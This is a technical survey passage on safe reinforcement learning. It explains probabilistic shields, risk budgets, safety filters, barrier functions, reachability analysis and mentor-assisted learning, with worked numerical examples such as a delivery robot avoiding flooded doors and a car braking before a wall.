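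A longer horizon would not solve the whole problem, because shields of this type guarantee no overall level of safety, as Heck, Macák and colleagues (2026) point out in *Shields to Guarantee Probabilistic Safety in MDPs*. Each check assumes that the agent will behave as safely as possible afterwards, but the agent may take another allowed risk at the next step. Ten allowed risks of 5% each combine to a total risk of about 40%.

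Heck and colleagues also prove that no probabilistic shield can both guarantee a limit on the total risk and leave every safe policy unchanged. Suppose the limit is 50% and a coin toss sends the robot into a left or a right corridor, each with a dry door and a flooded one. A policy that takes the flooded door in only one of the corridors is within the limit, but a policy that takes it in both always ends in the water. On any run the shield observes only one corridor. If it allows the flooded door in both corridors, it allows the unsafe policy, and if it blocks the door in either corridor, it interferes with a safe one.

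### A budget for risk

Hamel-De le Court, Belardinelli and Goodall (2025), in *Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, get around this problem by adding a risk budget $q$ to the state. The budget limits the probability of ever reaching an unsafe state from there. When the agent chooses an action, it also chooses a budget $q'(s')$ for every possible next state, subject to

$$\sum_{s'} P(s'\mid s,a)\,q'(s') \ \le\ q \qquad \text{and} \qquad q'(s') \ \ge\ \text{lowest possible risk from } s'.$$

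The first condition means the budget never rises on average. The second requires it to be 1 in an unsafe state, because the risk there is already 1. So if the robot starts with a budget of 0.05, its probability of ever reaching an unsafe state is at most 5%.

In the two-corridor example, the robot can assign a budget of 1 to the left corridor and 0 to the right one before the coin toss, which averages 0.5. The budget of 0 commits it to the dry door in the right corridor, so the shield can safely allow the flooded door in the left one. A shield without budgets has no record of what the robot would have done in the other corridor.

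If the model's safety-relevant probabilities are correct, every policy the agent runs in training meets the limit. This is zero violation during learning, again without a failure probability. Accidents can still happen, because the limit is on their probability. Over 500 games, a 1% limit allows an average of five captures.

The experiments used limits between 0.1% and 5%. The largest experiment was a version of *Pac-Man* with one ghost, whose safety model had more than 100,000 states even without the coins. The shielded agent stayed within its limit throughout training in every test. It also earned more reward than CPO and a primal-dual method, which appeared to learn the constraints but earned little reward.

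The paper acknowledges that violations may occur earlier, while the data for computing the lowest possible risks are being collected. It suggests that a known safe policy with some random exploration could in theory collect these data without violations. OptPess-LP and DOPE also need a known safe policy to start from.

### The 299 trials before the shield

Suppose the designers have no model and want the shield to allow a certain door only if its risk of deep water is at most 1%. To find out, the robot has to go through the door. If the risk were above 1%, the probability of $n$ safe trips in a row would be less than $0.99^n$. For 95% confidence they need

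$$0.99^n \le 0.05, \qquad \text{that is,} \qquad n \ \ge\ \frac{\ln 0.05}{\ln 0.99} \approx 298.1,$$

so the robot must make 299 trips without a single accident. The shield cannot protect it on those trips, because the designers need their results to compute the shield.

| True risk of the door | Expected accidents in 299 trips | Chance that the door passes | Expected accidents per 1,000 later trips, if it passes |
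|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 15 | practically none | 50 |
| 1% | 3 | 5% | 10 |
| 0.1% | 0.3 | 74% | 1 |
| 0.01% | 0.03 | 97% | 0.1 |

The designers could stop after the first accident, which would avoid most of the 15 accidents in the first row. But they would reject a quarter of the doors whose risk is 0.1%. If they allow one accident, the test takes 473 trips.

Certifying all 80 of the robot's state-action pairs for the whole building at once, with 95% confidence, takes 735 trials of each pair, or 58,800 in total. Even then, a run of ten steps with a 1% risk each has a 9.6% risk overall.

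Prior knowledge can make the trials acceptable. Under a limit on expected cost, a robot with a known route and a slack of 1 could try the door on one run in nine, and the trials would take about 2,700 runs in total. A stepwise limit leaves no slack, so the designers need a simulator or some other source of knowledge about the door.

In *Robust Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning*, Hamel-De le Court, Badings and colleagues (2026) sample each state and action in a simulator to build a confidence set with an interval for every transition probability. Their shield uses a pessimistic estimate of risk. The intervals allow for errors in both directions, so the door example would require 368 safe trips instead of 299.

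The experiments used between 10 and 20,000 samples for each state-action pair in several small games. Shields based on single best estimates often missed the required safety level when the number of samples was small or moderate. The interval-based shields met it, but in one version of *Pac-Man* they could not be built from small samples because no policy was safe under the worst case. The theorem is stronger evidence of safety than these tests, because each evaluation used only 15 episodes, and a policy that violates the constraint in 5% of episodes has a 46% chance of completing 15 without a violation.

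Because samples alone cannot rule out a rare transition, the method also needs a list of possible transitions or a lower bound on their probabilities.

*Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning* (2026) computes a similar worst-case shield from a fixed set of past data. The shield then applies whenever the agent acts, but someone had to collect the data without it, and any accidents happened during collection.

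### Learning the shield during training

Without a simulator or earlier data, the agent has to learn the shield and the policy at the same time. The algorithm in *Dynamic Shielding for Reinforcement Learning in Black-Box Environments* (Waga, Castellano and colleagues, 2022) starts with no model and builds a finite-state one from the agent's experience during training. It merges situations that have led to similar results and regularly computes a new shield by solving the same kind of game as before.

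This shield blocks actions that have already ended badly, and can also block an untried action if the model treats it like a harmful one. For example, after one collision with a wall, the robot might avoid a similar collision in another corridor. The shield allows actions it has no information about, because otherwise the agent would stop exploring, so new kinds of accident can still happen. In experiments, the method significantly reduced undesired events during training, but it cannot guarantee that none will occur.

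*Adaptive Probabilistic Shielding by Learning MDPs for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Brorholt, Galesloot and colleagues, 2026) describes the dilemma that arises when an action's risk is known only to lie within an interval. If the data put the risk between 10% and 30% and the limit is 20%, a pessimistic shield blocks the action, so the agent may never collect the data that would show it to be safe. An optimistic shield allows the action, which may lead to an accident.

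Their agent knows which transitions are possible but not how likely they are. By default, its shield is pessimistic and updates every 1,000 episodes. It allows actions with a risk of at most 5% over the next 100 steps. If no action meets that limit, it allows those whose risk is within one percentage point of the lowest.

For the first 1,000 episodes, the shield has no data. Almost every action looks unsafe, so the agent mostly relies on the fallback rule, which compares risk estimates that are still guesses. After one or two updates, the shield usually finds actions that meet the 5% threshold in four of the five test environments. It takes longer in the fifth, where an aircraft has to avoid another that moves at random.

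During training, 5% of the agent's actions are random and ignore the shield, an average of five in a 100-step episode. When Brorholt and colleagues restricted random actions to those the shield allowed, the agent eventually stopped trying new actions and missed better routes in two environments.

In most environments, training with the learned shield led to about as many violations as training with a shield computed from the true probabilities. The final policies trained with the learned shield were unsafe in 0% to 8.3% of episodes, depending on the environment, averaged over 100 training runs. In one environment, the agent collects rewards near a gravity well and must not crash into it. The final policies there were unsafe in 3.9% of episodes, compared with 99.2% without a shield and 4.5% with the shield computed from the true probabilities. The 8.3% rate occurred in the aircraft environment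 and exceeds the shield's 5% threshold, partly because the shield relied heavily on its fallback rule there.

The lookahead also affected safety in another environment, where the agent chooses between a safe road and a more rewarding one that is unsafe in 40.1% of episodes. With a lookahead of 75 steps or fewer, the shield let it learn to take the dangerous road. With 100 steps, the final policies were never unsafe.

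### Learned predictions and changing dynamics

For large problems, an agent can check its actions against a learned neural model instead of a table of transitions. The shield in *Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (Goodall and Belardinelli, 2023) estimates risk by simulating possible futures in such a model. The agent could easily simulate 299 futures before every step, but even if all were safe, this would show only that the risk is low in the model. The model is least reliable early in training and in states the agent has rarely visited.

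*ProSh* (2025) uses a risk budget without a model of the dynamics. Its guarantee, proved for deterministic environments, depends on the accuracy of a learned component called the backup critic. *ProSh* suggests that a safety margin matched to the critic's current accuracy could protect the agent early in training, but leaves this to future work.

Even an accurate shield can become wrong if the dynamics change. *Adaptive Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning under Hidden-Parameter Dynamics Shifts* (Kwon, Ingebrand and colleagues, 2025) studies changes in hidden quantities such as friction or gravity. Its shield infers the current dynamics from recent transitions and predicts the risk of each action. It then adds an error margin using conformal prediction, a statistical method that sets the margin from the size of past errors. In simulated robot tasks, the shield balanced reward and safety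 better than the methods it was compared with, including under dynamics that were not part of training. The paper's theorem relates prediction errors to the average cost rate, so it does not rule out a violation at any particular step.

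## Safety filters and fallback controllers

A shield for the water tank can check each of 602 states, but a car or a robot arm has continuous positions and speeds, and its designers often know the dynamics only roughly. A safety filter handles such systems with a fallback, a controller that keeps the system safe but may do the task badly. The filter allows any action after which the fallback could still keep the system safe under every model consistent with the data. Otherwise, it changes the action or hands control to the fallback.

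### Stopping within 20 metres

Suppose a car is learning to drive on a track that ends at a wall 20 metres ahead. The fallback is full braking. The engineers know that full braking slows the car by between 4 and 6 m/s², but not by how much within that range. At speed $v$ and deceleration $a$, the car needs $v^2/(2a)$ metres to stop. The filter has to allow for the weakest braking that is still possible, so the speed limit is

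$$v \le \sqrt{2 \times 4 \times 20} \approx 12.6 \text{ m/s}.$$

If the engineers were certain of 6 m/s², it would be 15.5 m/s.

| Weakest braking not ruled out (m/s²) | Highest safe speed (m/s) | Stopping distance from that speed if braking is really 6 m/s² (m) |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 15.5 | 20 |
| 5 | 14.1 | 16.7 |
| 4 | 12.6 | 13.3 |
| 2 | 8.9 | 6.7 |
| no lower bound | 0 | 0 |

A bound on the dynamics can therefore replace exact knowledge, but it reduces performance. If the filter assumes a braking deceleration of 4 m/s² and the brakes really achieve 6, the car drives 18% slower than it safely could. Without any bound, it can't move at all. A wrong bound is worse than a loose one. If the filter assumes 6 and the brakes achieve only 4, a car that brakes from 15.5 m/s hits the wall at 8.9 m/s.

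The car can improve the bound safely because it measures its deceleration every time it brakes. Once the data rule out decelerations below 5 m/s², the speed limit rises to 14.1 m/s.

A filter checks each action. Suppose the car is 20 metres from the wall at 12 m/s, and the learner selects an acceleration of 3 m/s² for the next 0.1 seconds. The car would then have 18.8 metres left but might need 18.9 to stop. The filter can reduce the acceleration to 2.6 m/s², about the most that still leaves enough room.

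This check was easy because the stopping distance has a formula. For other systems, a filter can search for a backup plan at every step, test an inequality, or look up a set of safe states computed in advance.

### Predictive safety filters

Wabersich and Zeilinger (2018), in *Safe exploration of nonlinear dynamical systems*, search for a plan. At every time step, their filter

1. receives the learner's proposed action,
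2. looks for a sequence of $N$ actions that begins as close as possible to the proposed one, stays within all limits and ends in a terminal safe set,
3. executes only the first action and repeats the search at the next step.

The terminal safe set is a region in which a known controller can keep the system safe forever. For the car, it could be all states in which the car is stationary before the wall. Without this set, a filter that looked only half a second ahead would let the car drive at 20 m/s towards a wall 20 metres away, because half a second later the car would still be 10 metres short of it. The car would then hit the wall, because stopping from 20 m/s takes at least 33 metres.

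The filter also needs recursive feasibility, meaning that a safe plan now guarantees a safe plan at the next step. With an exact model, if the filter finds 20 safe actions and executes the first, the other 19 still lead to the terminal set. If it then can't find a new 20-step plan, it can follow the remaining actions until the known controller takes over.

With an inexact model, the system ends up slightly off the planned path, and the rest of the old plan might cross a limit. Wabersich and Zeilinger therefore tighten the limits more for steps further ahead. Step $i$ of the plan has to stay within a fraction $1-\epsilon_i$ of each limit, where

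$$\epsilon_i = \epsilon\,\frac{1-\sqrt{\rho^{\,i}}}{1-\sqrt{\rho}}.$$

The parameter $\epsilon$ sets the size of the margin, and $\rho$ describes how quickly a controller could steer the system back towards its plan. With the values from the paper's experiment, $\epsilon = 0.02$ and $\rho = 0.99$, a plan may use 98% of each limit one step ahead but only 62% twenty steps ahead. After one step, the twentieth action of the old plan becomes the nineteenth of the new one, and its limit loosens by 1.8 percentage points, which leaves room for the model's error.

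Their theorem guarantees that, with a chosen probability, the system stays within its limits at all times. It requires

- a terminal safe set and a controller that works there,
- dynamics that allow some controller to correct small deviations from a plan, although the filter never has to compute that controller,
- an error bound that holds at every step with the chosen probability, is small enough for the chosen margin, and changes smoothly from state to state,
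- a safe plan at the start.

The filter also rejects plans that pass through regions where its model is too uncertain. The learner can therefore approach unfamiliar states only as fast as the data improve the model. If the initial model is too poor, there may be no acceptable first plan.

The filter doesn't depend on how the learner works, so it could also supervise a human, such as a student driver. Wabersich and Zeilinger tested it on a simulated pendulum that had to swing up to 180 degrees without passing 185. The model started with a little data from near the hanging position. The terminal set was the region within 30 degrees of hanging straight down, at low speed, where the motor can switch off. After eight episodes, or 30 seconds of experience, the pendulum reached the top without a violation, whereas the same learner without the filter broke the limits. However, they chose the margin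 by simulation and allowed for errors of only one standard deviation, so the experiment doesn't test the probability in the theorem.

Small departures from the assumptions can leave such a filter with no plan. In *Predictive control barrier functions* (2021), Wabersich and Zeilinger add a second planning problem that allows constraint violations but penalises them. This problem always has a solution, which steers the system back to states from which a safe plan exists, but the system may violate its constraints on the way.

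### Barrier functions with learned error bounds

A control barrier function replaces the search for a plan with a single inequality. The function $h$ is zero or positive at safe states and negative elsewhere, and the filter requires

$$h(s_{t+1}) \ \ge\ (1-\eta)\,h(s_t)$$

at every step, for some $\eta$ between 0 and 1. With $\eta = 0.2$, $h$ may fall by at most 20% per step, so it can get close to zero but never cross it.

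*End-to-End Safe Reinforcement Learning through Barrier Functions* (Cheng, Orosz and colleagues, 2019) uses this condition with a model that may be quite wrong. Its agent, RL-CBF, starts with a rough model and learns the model's error with a Gaussian process. The filter subtracts a multiple of the remaining uncertainty from the predicted $h$, then finds the smallest correction to the learner's action that satisfies the inequality.

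Suppose $h$ is the delivery robot's distance from deep water in metres, $\eta$ is 0.2, and each predicted movement may be wrong by up to 0.1 metres. The robot may then plan to move at most $0.2h - 0.1$ metres towards the water. This limit is 0.1 metres when the robot is 1 metre away and zero when it is half a metre away. If the robot is any closer, the filter makes it back away. If more data reduce the error to 0.04 metres, the robot can approach to within 0.2 metres. Uncertainty about the dynamics therefore makes a strip of floor near the water unusable, and the strip narrows as the robot learns.

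The condition is useful only if every safe state has an available action that satisfies it. The distance to the wall would be a bad barrier function for the car because it is still positive when a crash has become unavoidable. Subtracting the worst-case stopping distance gives $x - v^2/8$, which accounts for the brakes' limits. Cheng and colleagues assume they are given a valid function and acknowledge that finding one takes considerable computation.

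When no action satisfies the inequality, their filter picks the one with the smallest shortfall. If the shortfall never exceeds $\epsilon$, the guarantee is only that the system stays in the larger region where $h \ge -\epsilon/\eta$. With a shortfall of 0.05 metres, the robot could drive 0.25 metres into the water.

A filter can also interfere with learning. If the learner keeps proposing actions that would drive a car into an obstacle, and the filter keeps steering around it, the learner improves a policy that the car never follows. Cheng and colleagues therefore train a neural network to reproduce the filter's past corrections and add the network's output to the learner's next proposal. The learner then starts from behaviour that was safe, and the filter has less to correct.

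The first test of RL-CBF used a simulated pendulum that had to stay within 1 radian of upright. The initial model overstated the pendulum's mass and length by 40%, but the pendulum never left the safe region. Under the first policy it hovered near the edge, where the filter held it. By the end of training, the filter no longer had to intervene. The same learning algorithms without a filter severely violated the limit.

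In a second simulation, the agent controlled the fourth of five cars in a line and had to stay at least 2 metres from its neighbours. It had no violations with the filter, but almost all trials without the filter had collisions, even late in training.

The theorem guarantees safety with probability at least $1-\delta$, and the paper suggests two standard deviations for 95% confidence. As in Berkenkamp and colleagues' experiment, intervals this narrow give that confidence for each prediction separately, not for a whole training run. *Learning-based Parameterized Barrier Function for Safety-Critical Control of Unknown Systems* (2024) avoids the failure probability by using an error bound that always holds if the unknown part of the dynamics is as smooth as assumed. This bound is wider, so the filter is more cautious. *Safe Event-triggered Gaussian Process Learning for Barrier-Constrained Control*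 (2024) keeps the failure probability but guarantees safety for all future time. This guarantee assumes that small enough learning errors cannot make the barrier function invalid.

### Reachability analysis

The third design uses Hamilton–Jacobi reachability to compute the safe states in advance, much as a shield does, but for continuous motion. The method models control as a game between the controller and a disturbance of limited strength, such as wind, and finds all states from which the controller can stay safe whatever the disturbance does. For example, if a slope or the wind could cancel up to 1 m/s² of the car's braking, the worst-case braking would be 3 m/s² and the speed limit 20 metres from the wall would drop to 11.0 m/s.

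Fisac and Akametalu (2017), in *A General Safety Framework for Learning-Based Control in Uncertain Robotic Systems*, let the learner do anything inside this set. Their filter intervenes when the system reaches the edge, or when new observations reduce confidence in the computed guarantee. The second trigger matters because the bound on the disturbance may be wrong. Suppose the car brakes gently at first, and full braking turns out to achieve only 3.5 m/s², below the engineers' worst-case estimate. The filter should slow the car immediately, even though it is still inside the computed set. But the warning could come too late, because a car travelling at 12.6 m/s with 20 metres left would need about 23 metres to stop.

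They tested the framework on a real quadrotor, a small aircraft with four rotors, which the safety analysis treated as a simple moving point. The quadrotor learned to fly by policy-gradient reinforcement learning without crashing, and retreated when the experimenters introduced a strong disturbance in mid-flight. *Hamilton-Jacobi Reachability* (2017), an overview of the field, describes a related test in which a quadrotor withstood disturbances only when it updated its model during flight.

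Wabersich and Zeilinger argue that earlier frameworks of this kind either handle only simple models or become impractical for complex systems. Their filter plans only from the current state, so it doesn't need to compute the whole safe set.

### SOOPER: a fallback that also guides learning

None of these filters guarantees that the learner will find the best safe policy, because the learner might never try the actions that would show a better policy to be safe. SOOPER, by Wendl and colleagues, combines a fallback with an incentive to explore. Its constraint is a limit $\tau$ on expected discounted cost.

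The fallback is a conservative prior policy, trained in a simulator or from past data. It has to satisfy the constraint under every model in the agent's initial confidence set. Before each action, the agent estimates what it would cost to take that action and then follow the prior policy for the rest of the episode:

$$Q_n(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty}\gamma^t\Big(c(s_t,a_t) + \lambda\,\|\sigma_n(s_t,a_t)\|\Big)\right].$$

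The expectation uses the average prediction of the model learned by episode $n$, and $\sigma_n$ is the model's uncertainty. The penalty $\lambda\|\sigma_n\|$ makes this cost value pessimistic. If $\lambda$ is large enough, this value is at least as high as the cost under the worst model in the confidence set, so the agent doesn't have to find that model.

The agent also keeps a running count $C_t$ of the discounted cost so far in the episode. It takes the learner's action only if

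$$C_t + \gamma^t\,Q_n(s_t,a_t) < \tau.$$

Otherwise, the prior policy takes over until the episode ends. Suppose the limit is 2, $\gamma$ is 0.9 and the robot has a count of 0.8 after five steps. An action with a pessimistic value of 1.5 gives a total of $0.8 + 0.59\times1.5 = 1.69$, so the robot may take it. With a value of 2.5, the total is 2.28, so the robot switches to its prior policy.

The safety proof resembles the argument for recursive feasibility. When an action passes the test, the agent can take it and then follow the prior policy without exceeding the limit on expected cost. At the next step, either another action passes or the agent switches to the prior policy, whose expected cost the previous test already included. If the first action fails, the agent follows the prior policy, which is assumed to be safe, for the whole episode. Therefore, with probability at least $1-\delta$,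 every training episode meets the limit on expected cost.

### Learning where the fallback would take over

The learner trains in its model, where unsafe actions do no harm. Each simulated run ends where the real agent would switch to the prior policy, and the learner then receives a final reward equal to a low estimate of what the prior policy would earn from there. If a run earns 3 before the switch and the prior policy would earn at least 2 more, the run is worth 5. A route that earns 7 without triggering the switch is worth more, so training favours it. Ordinary reinforcement learning can solve this problem because the cost limit now appears only as a rule for ending runs.

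The learner also earns a bonus for visiting uncertain states. Better data there make the pessimistic cost value less pessimistic, so the agent can take more actions without triggering the switch. Unlike ActSafe, which ignores reward while exploring, SOOPER explores and pursues reward at the same time. This allows Wendl and colleagues to bound its regret over $N$ episodes by order

$$\Gamma^{7/2}\sqrt{N}.$$

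The information gain $\Gamma$ measures how much can be learned about the dynamics from roughly $N\log N$ observations. For very smooth dynamics, it grows only like a power of $\log N$. If it grows at least as fast as $N^{1/7}$, the bound is no longer sublinear.

The theorems rest on four assumptions:

1. **Noise:** each transition has independent Gaussian noise with mean zero and the same variance.
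2. **Smoothness:** the dynamics, rewards and costs change at limited rates, and the agent knows these limits.
3. **Regularity:** the dynamics belong to a class of functions described by a kernel, with a known bound on their complexity.
4. **A safe prior policy:** the policy meets the constraint under every model in the initial set. It also chooses its actions with some randomness, and its expected future cost is no higher than that of the best safe policy in any state.

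The last part of the fourth assumption is demanding because it includes states that the prior policy would never visit. If that part doesn't hold, SOOPER may find only the best policy it can safely reach from its prior. The analysis also assumes that the confidence set contains the true dynamics throughout and that the best safe policy has some slack.

The penalty in the theorem can be enormous. It is

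$$\lambda = \bar C\;\frac{\gamma}{1-\gamma}\;\frac{(1+\sqrt{d_S})\,\beta}{\sigma},$$

where $d_S$ is the number of state variables, $\sigma$ the noise level, $\beta$ the width of the confidence set in units of $\sigma_n$, and $\bar C$ the larger of the highest cost per step and a constant of the kernel. With $\bar C = 1$, $\gamma = 0.99$, $d_S = 4$, $\beta = 2$ and $\sigma = 0.1$, $\lambda$ is 5,940. Even a model uncertainty of 0.001 at every step would then add 594 to the estimated cost, although the true discounted cost could never exceed 100. The prior policy would stay in control for a very long time. In their experiments, Wendl and colleagues instead treat $\lambda$ as an adjustable setting and measure uncertainty by the disagreement among several neural networks.

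### SOOPER in simulation and on a race car

The simulated tests covered five tasks, including balancing, walking and driving around obstacles. Wendl and colleagues trained each prior policy under slightly wrong dynamics, such as a different pole length or motor strength, and then continued training under the correct ones. They compared SOOPER with three methods that started from the same prior policy:

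- SAILR, which also switches to a backup policy and ends learning episodes there,
- CRPO, which has no safety guarantee during learning,
- a standard primal-dual method, which has none either.

The experiments used five random seeds per method and recorded the highest cost at any point in training, usually averaged over 128 runs. SOOPER was the only method that stayed within the limit on every task. Its reward roughly matched or exceeded that of every other method that was safe on the same task. It also remained safe when it controlled a pole from 64-by-64-pixel images, and when its prior policy came from 2 million recorded transitions instead of a simulator.

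The hardware test used a remote-controlled race car that had to reach a goal behind three tyres, choosing an action 60 times a second. After training on the real car, SOOPER earned roughly twice as much reward as the prior policy, which came from a simulator. Its average cost over five training runs stayed within the limit throughout. In a second test, the prior policy came from 25,000 real transitions, about ten minutes of driving, and SOOPER again improved on it safely. The cost of hitting a tyre was proportional to the car's kinetic energy, so a light touch added much less than a crash, and the average cost could stay within the limit even if the car sometimes touched a tyre.

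Further tests changed one part of the method at a time:

- When simulated runs no longer ended at the switch, the agent didn't learn to avoid situations that triggered the prior policy, and its costs stayed high.
- A hand-written fallback that simply braked kept a robot safe but slowed its learning. With a smaller target than the one used to train the prior policy, agents that learned from scratch failed to master the task within 200 episodes.
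- Random disturbances of up to 0.25 on actions between −1 and 1 did not cause violations, although they break the noise assumption and the prior policies had trained without them.

Wendl and colleagues leave two harder cases to future work: limits on entering particular states, and learning in a single run without resets.

### Certificates learned together with the policy

Each of these guarantees depends on a certificate that proves a state or action safe, such as a terminal set, a barrier function or a prior policy. Some methods try to learn this certificate by trial and error while learning the policy. An influential example is SSAC (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2021, *Learn Zero-Constraint-Violation Policy in Model-Free Constrained Reinforcement Learning*).

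SSAC uses a safety index $\phi$ that rises as danger approaches. For avoiding obstacles it is

$$\phi = \sigma_0 + d_{\min}^{\,n} - d^{\,n} - k\,\dot d,$$

where $d$ is the distance to the obstacle, $d_{\min}$ the smallest acceptable distance, and $\dot d$ the rate at which the distance changes. The designers choose the constants $\sigma_0$, $n$ and $k$. With $\sigma_0 = 0.1$, $n = 2$, $k = 1$ and a minimum distance of 1 metre, a robot 3 metres from an obstacle has an index of −5.9 if it approaches at 2 m/s, and 1.1 if it approaches at 9 m/s. The index can thus signal danger before the robot gets too close.

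An action counts as safe if it lowers a positive index by a set amount or to zero, and keeps a negative index from rising above zero. The agent must therefore predict how each action will change the index. Barrier filters predict this with a model, whereas SSAC uses a neural network trained on the agent's own experience. A second network sets a separate Lagrange multiplier for each state.

The "zero" in Ma and colleagues' title applies only to the finished policy. They state that they cannot guarantee zero violation during training, and they report some violations early on. This is expected, since an untrained network cannot identify which actions raise the index. Their convergence theorem holds in the limit of infinite training and assumes that every state has a safe action.

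On four Safety Gym tasks, the trained SSAC policies had no violations, while CPO and two Lagrangian methods still had a few. SSAC earned less reward, partly because some of the other agents drove straight through hazards. In a simulated left turn at a junction, about 0.5% of SSAC's results still incurred a cost. Ma and colleagues attribute this to other cars that ran into the agent's car after it had stopped. They suggest training the network before the agent acts in the real world, which would supply some of the missing prior knowledge.

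*A Control Barrier Function-Constrained Model Predictive Control Framework for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trains a barrier function on examples of safe and unsafe states and uses it inside a planner. The paper then bounds the probability that the system leaves the learned safe set within a given time. This bound applies to the real safe set only if the learned set lies entirely inside it and the system starts in the learned set. The bound also depends on the accuracy of the learned dynamics. Collecting the unsafe examples from the real system would itself violate the safety constraints.

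## Asking for help, stopping and resetting

A robot that faces two unmarked doors could ask someone who works in the building which one is dry. It would then need neither a safe starting policy nor a model, because it would get the missing knowledge while it learns. Outside help can also be a button that stops the robot before it does harm, a person who carries it back to its dock, or a supervisor who blocks dangerous actions. When the robot relies on such help, its safety depends on what the helper can actually do.

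### What a mentor provides

Plaut and colleagues study an agent that can ask a mentor for help. At each step the agent sees its situation $x_t$, described by $n$ numbers, and either chooses an action itself or asks. If it asks, the mentor names the action they would take, and the agent takes it. The agent gets no other feedback, because in reality people can see whether a catastrophe (any irreparable harm) happened, but not how likely it was.

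Let $\mu_t(x,a)$ be the probability that action $a$ in situation $x$ avoids catastrophe at step $t$, if none has happened before. The probability of getting through all $T$ steps is

$$\prod_{t=1}^{T} \mu_t(x_t,a_t).$$

Regret is the mentor's value of this product minus the agent's. The goal is for both regret and the share of steps on which the agent asks for help to approach zero as the planned run gets longer.

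### One answer for many situations

The agent may never see exactly the same situation twice, so it has to reuse answers. Plaut and colleagues assume that an answer loses value only gradually with distance. If $\pi^m$ is the mentor's policy, then for any two situations $x$ and $x'$

$$\big|\mu_t(x,\pi^m(x)) - \mu_t(x,\pi^m(x'))\big| \ \le\ L\,\|x-x'\|.$$

Suppose the only number is the depth of a puddle, and $L$ is 0.1 percentage points per centimetre. If the mentor has told the robot to drive through a puddle 2 cm deep, driving through one 2.5 cm deep is at most 0.05 percentage points riskier than whatever the mentor would do there.

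The description has to reflect what matters for safety. The sequel to this work gives the example of spots on an X-ray, where spots of 3 mm and 3.1 mm usually carry a similar risk of cancer. If the risk jumped at 3 mm, a good description would have to place the two sizes far apart.

### Why a few questions may not be enough

An agent that rarely asks for help can be unsafe even if it reuses the answers it gets. Plaut and colleagues give a counterexample in which each situation is a random number between 0 and 1 and the agent has two actions. They divide the range into many sections and set the right action separately for each, so the agent can't use an answer from one section to choose an action in the next.

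With a million steps, 10,000 sections and $L = 1$, an agent that asks 1,000 times has answers for at most a tenth of the sections, so it guesses on about 900,000 steps and is wrong on about 450,000. Each wrong action adds, on average, a one in 40,000 risk of catastrophe. The agent's chance of avoiding catastrophe is about $e^{-450{,}000/40{,}000}$, or one in 77,000, although the mentor is perfectly safe. In general, if the share of steps on which the agent asks approaches zero, the worst-case regret approaches 1.

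### Few mistakes, each of them small

The counterexample works because the mentor's policy can be arbitrarily complicated. Plaut and colleagues get a positive result when the agent knows a class of policies that contains the mentor's and is simple enough to learn in ordinary online prediction, where mistakes are harmless. One such class is "drive through any puddle shallower than some depth", where only the depth is unknown. For this class, the situations must also be somewhat random, so that an adversary can't pick each depth exactly.

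Their algorithm combines two rules:

1. It gives a weight to each of a finite list of candidate policies, asks at random times, and lowers the weight of candidates that disagree with the mentor. It picks a candidate at random according to the weights.
2. Before it takes the candidate's action, it looks for the nearest situation in which it asked because the case was unfamiliar and the mentor chose that same action. If this is too far away, it asks again.

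The first rule makes mistakes rare, and the second limits the harm from each. If each situation is described by one number, $L = 1$ and the agent runs for a million steps, the distance threshold is 0.0001. Ignoring constants and logarithms, the agent makes about 100 mistakes, each adding at most 0.0001 to the risk, for a total of at most 0.01. It asks for help on about a tenth of its steps.

In general, the regret is of order $T^{-1/(2n+1)}$ and the number of questions of order $T^{(4n+1)/(4n+2)}$. Both get much worse as $n$ grows:

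| Numbers that describe a situation | Added risk, million steps | Share of steps with a question, million steps | Added risk, trillion steps | Share of steps with a question, trillion steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 10% | 0.01% | 1% |
| 3 | 14% | 37% | 2% | 14% |
| 10 | 52% | 72% | 27% | 52% |

### A single life without resets

A robot should also earn reward, and its actions affect which situations it faces next. *Safe Learning Under Irreversible Dynamics via Asking for Help* (Plaut, Liévano-Karim and colleagues, 2025) proves that an agent that gets only one attempt, with no resets, can do nearly as well as its mentor while asking for help less and less often. Plaut and colleagues had previously left this question open.

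The mentor and the agent run separately from the same starting state, and the agent is judged by how its total reward compares with the mentor's. Some earlier work instead judged the agent only on its choices in the states it reached. By that standard, a robot stuck in a flooded basement performs perfectly, because no action there is better than any other.

The proof treats an action as a possible catastrophe if it takes the agent away from where the mentor would have gone. If the agent's added risk over a run of $T$ steps is at most $R$, it loses at most about $(T+1)R$ in reward. Regret and the number of questions are both of order $T^{(2n+1)/(2n+2)}$. For a million steps, that expression is about 32,000 if $n=1$ and 530,000 if $n=10$. With $n=10$, the run must be $10^{22}$ times as long to reduce the fraction of steps on which the agent asks a question to a tenth of its value.

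The agent must measure distances between situations perfectly. Plaut and colleagues compare this to a perfect detector of unfamiliar inputs, which nobody has built. If the detector wrongly classifies a situation as familiar, the agent won't ask for help.

### What the mentor must get right

These theorems compare the agent with its mentor, so they don't guarantee safety if the mentor is unsafe. A mentor with a one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe per step has a 63% chance of causing one in a million steps, and an agent with zero regret would have the same chance. The agent also reuses the mentor's answers in similar situations, so a single wrong answer can lead to repeated mistakes. A late answer helps only if the agent can wait safely for it.

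The risk is exactly zero only if the mentor is never wrong and the agent either asks every time or reuses answers only where they are certain to be safe.

A positive limit on risk per step is easier to meet. Suppose the limit is 0.1% and the risk of the mentor's actions never exceeds 0.05%. With the puddle's value of $L$, the robot can safely reuse an answer at any depth within 0.5 cm of where it was given. If the robot copies the nearest answer within that distance and asks when there is none, it needs at most 20 answers for all depths from 0 to 10 cm. Every step then meets the limit, but the designers have to know both $L$ and how far the mentor's risk stays below the limit.

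Ebtekar and Cohen (2026), in *Golden Handcuffs make safer AI agents*, do not need a distance measure. Real rewards lie between 0 and 1, but their agent starts out believing that rewards as low as some large negative number $-L$ are possible. After a long run of good rewards, it therefore believes that trying anything new could lose it far more than it could gain. When its predicted value falls to −1 or below, a mentor takes over. Mentors also take over at random times so that the agent can learn from them. With a discount factor of 0.99, these random periods alone take up about 70% of steps around step one million and 4% around step one trillion.

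The agent provably does about as well as its best mentor, eventually and on almost all steps. Its own policy also provably never causes a simple event, meaning one that a short program could detect, before a mentor has caused it. Once a mentor has caused such an event, the guarantee no longer covers that event. The agent is also an idealisation that no computer could run exactly.

### Declining to act

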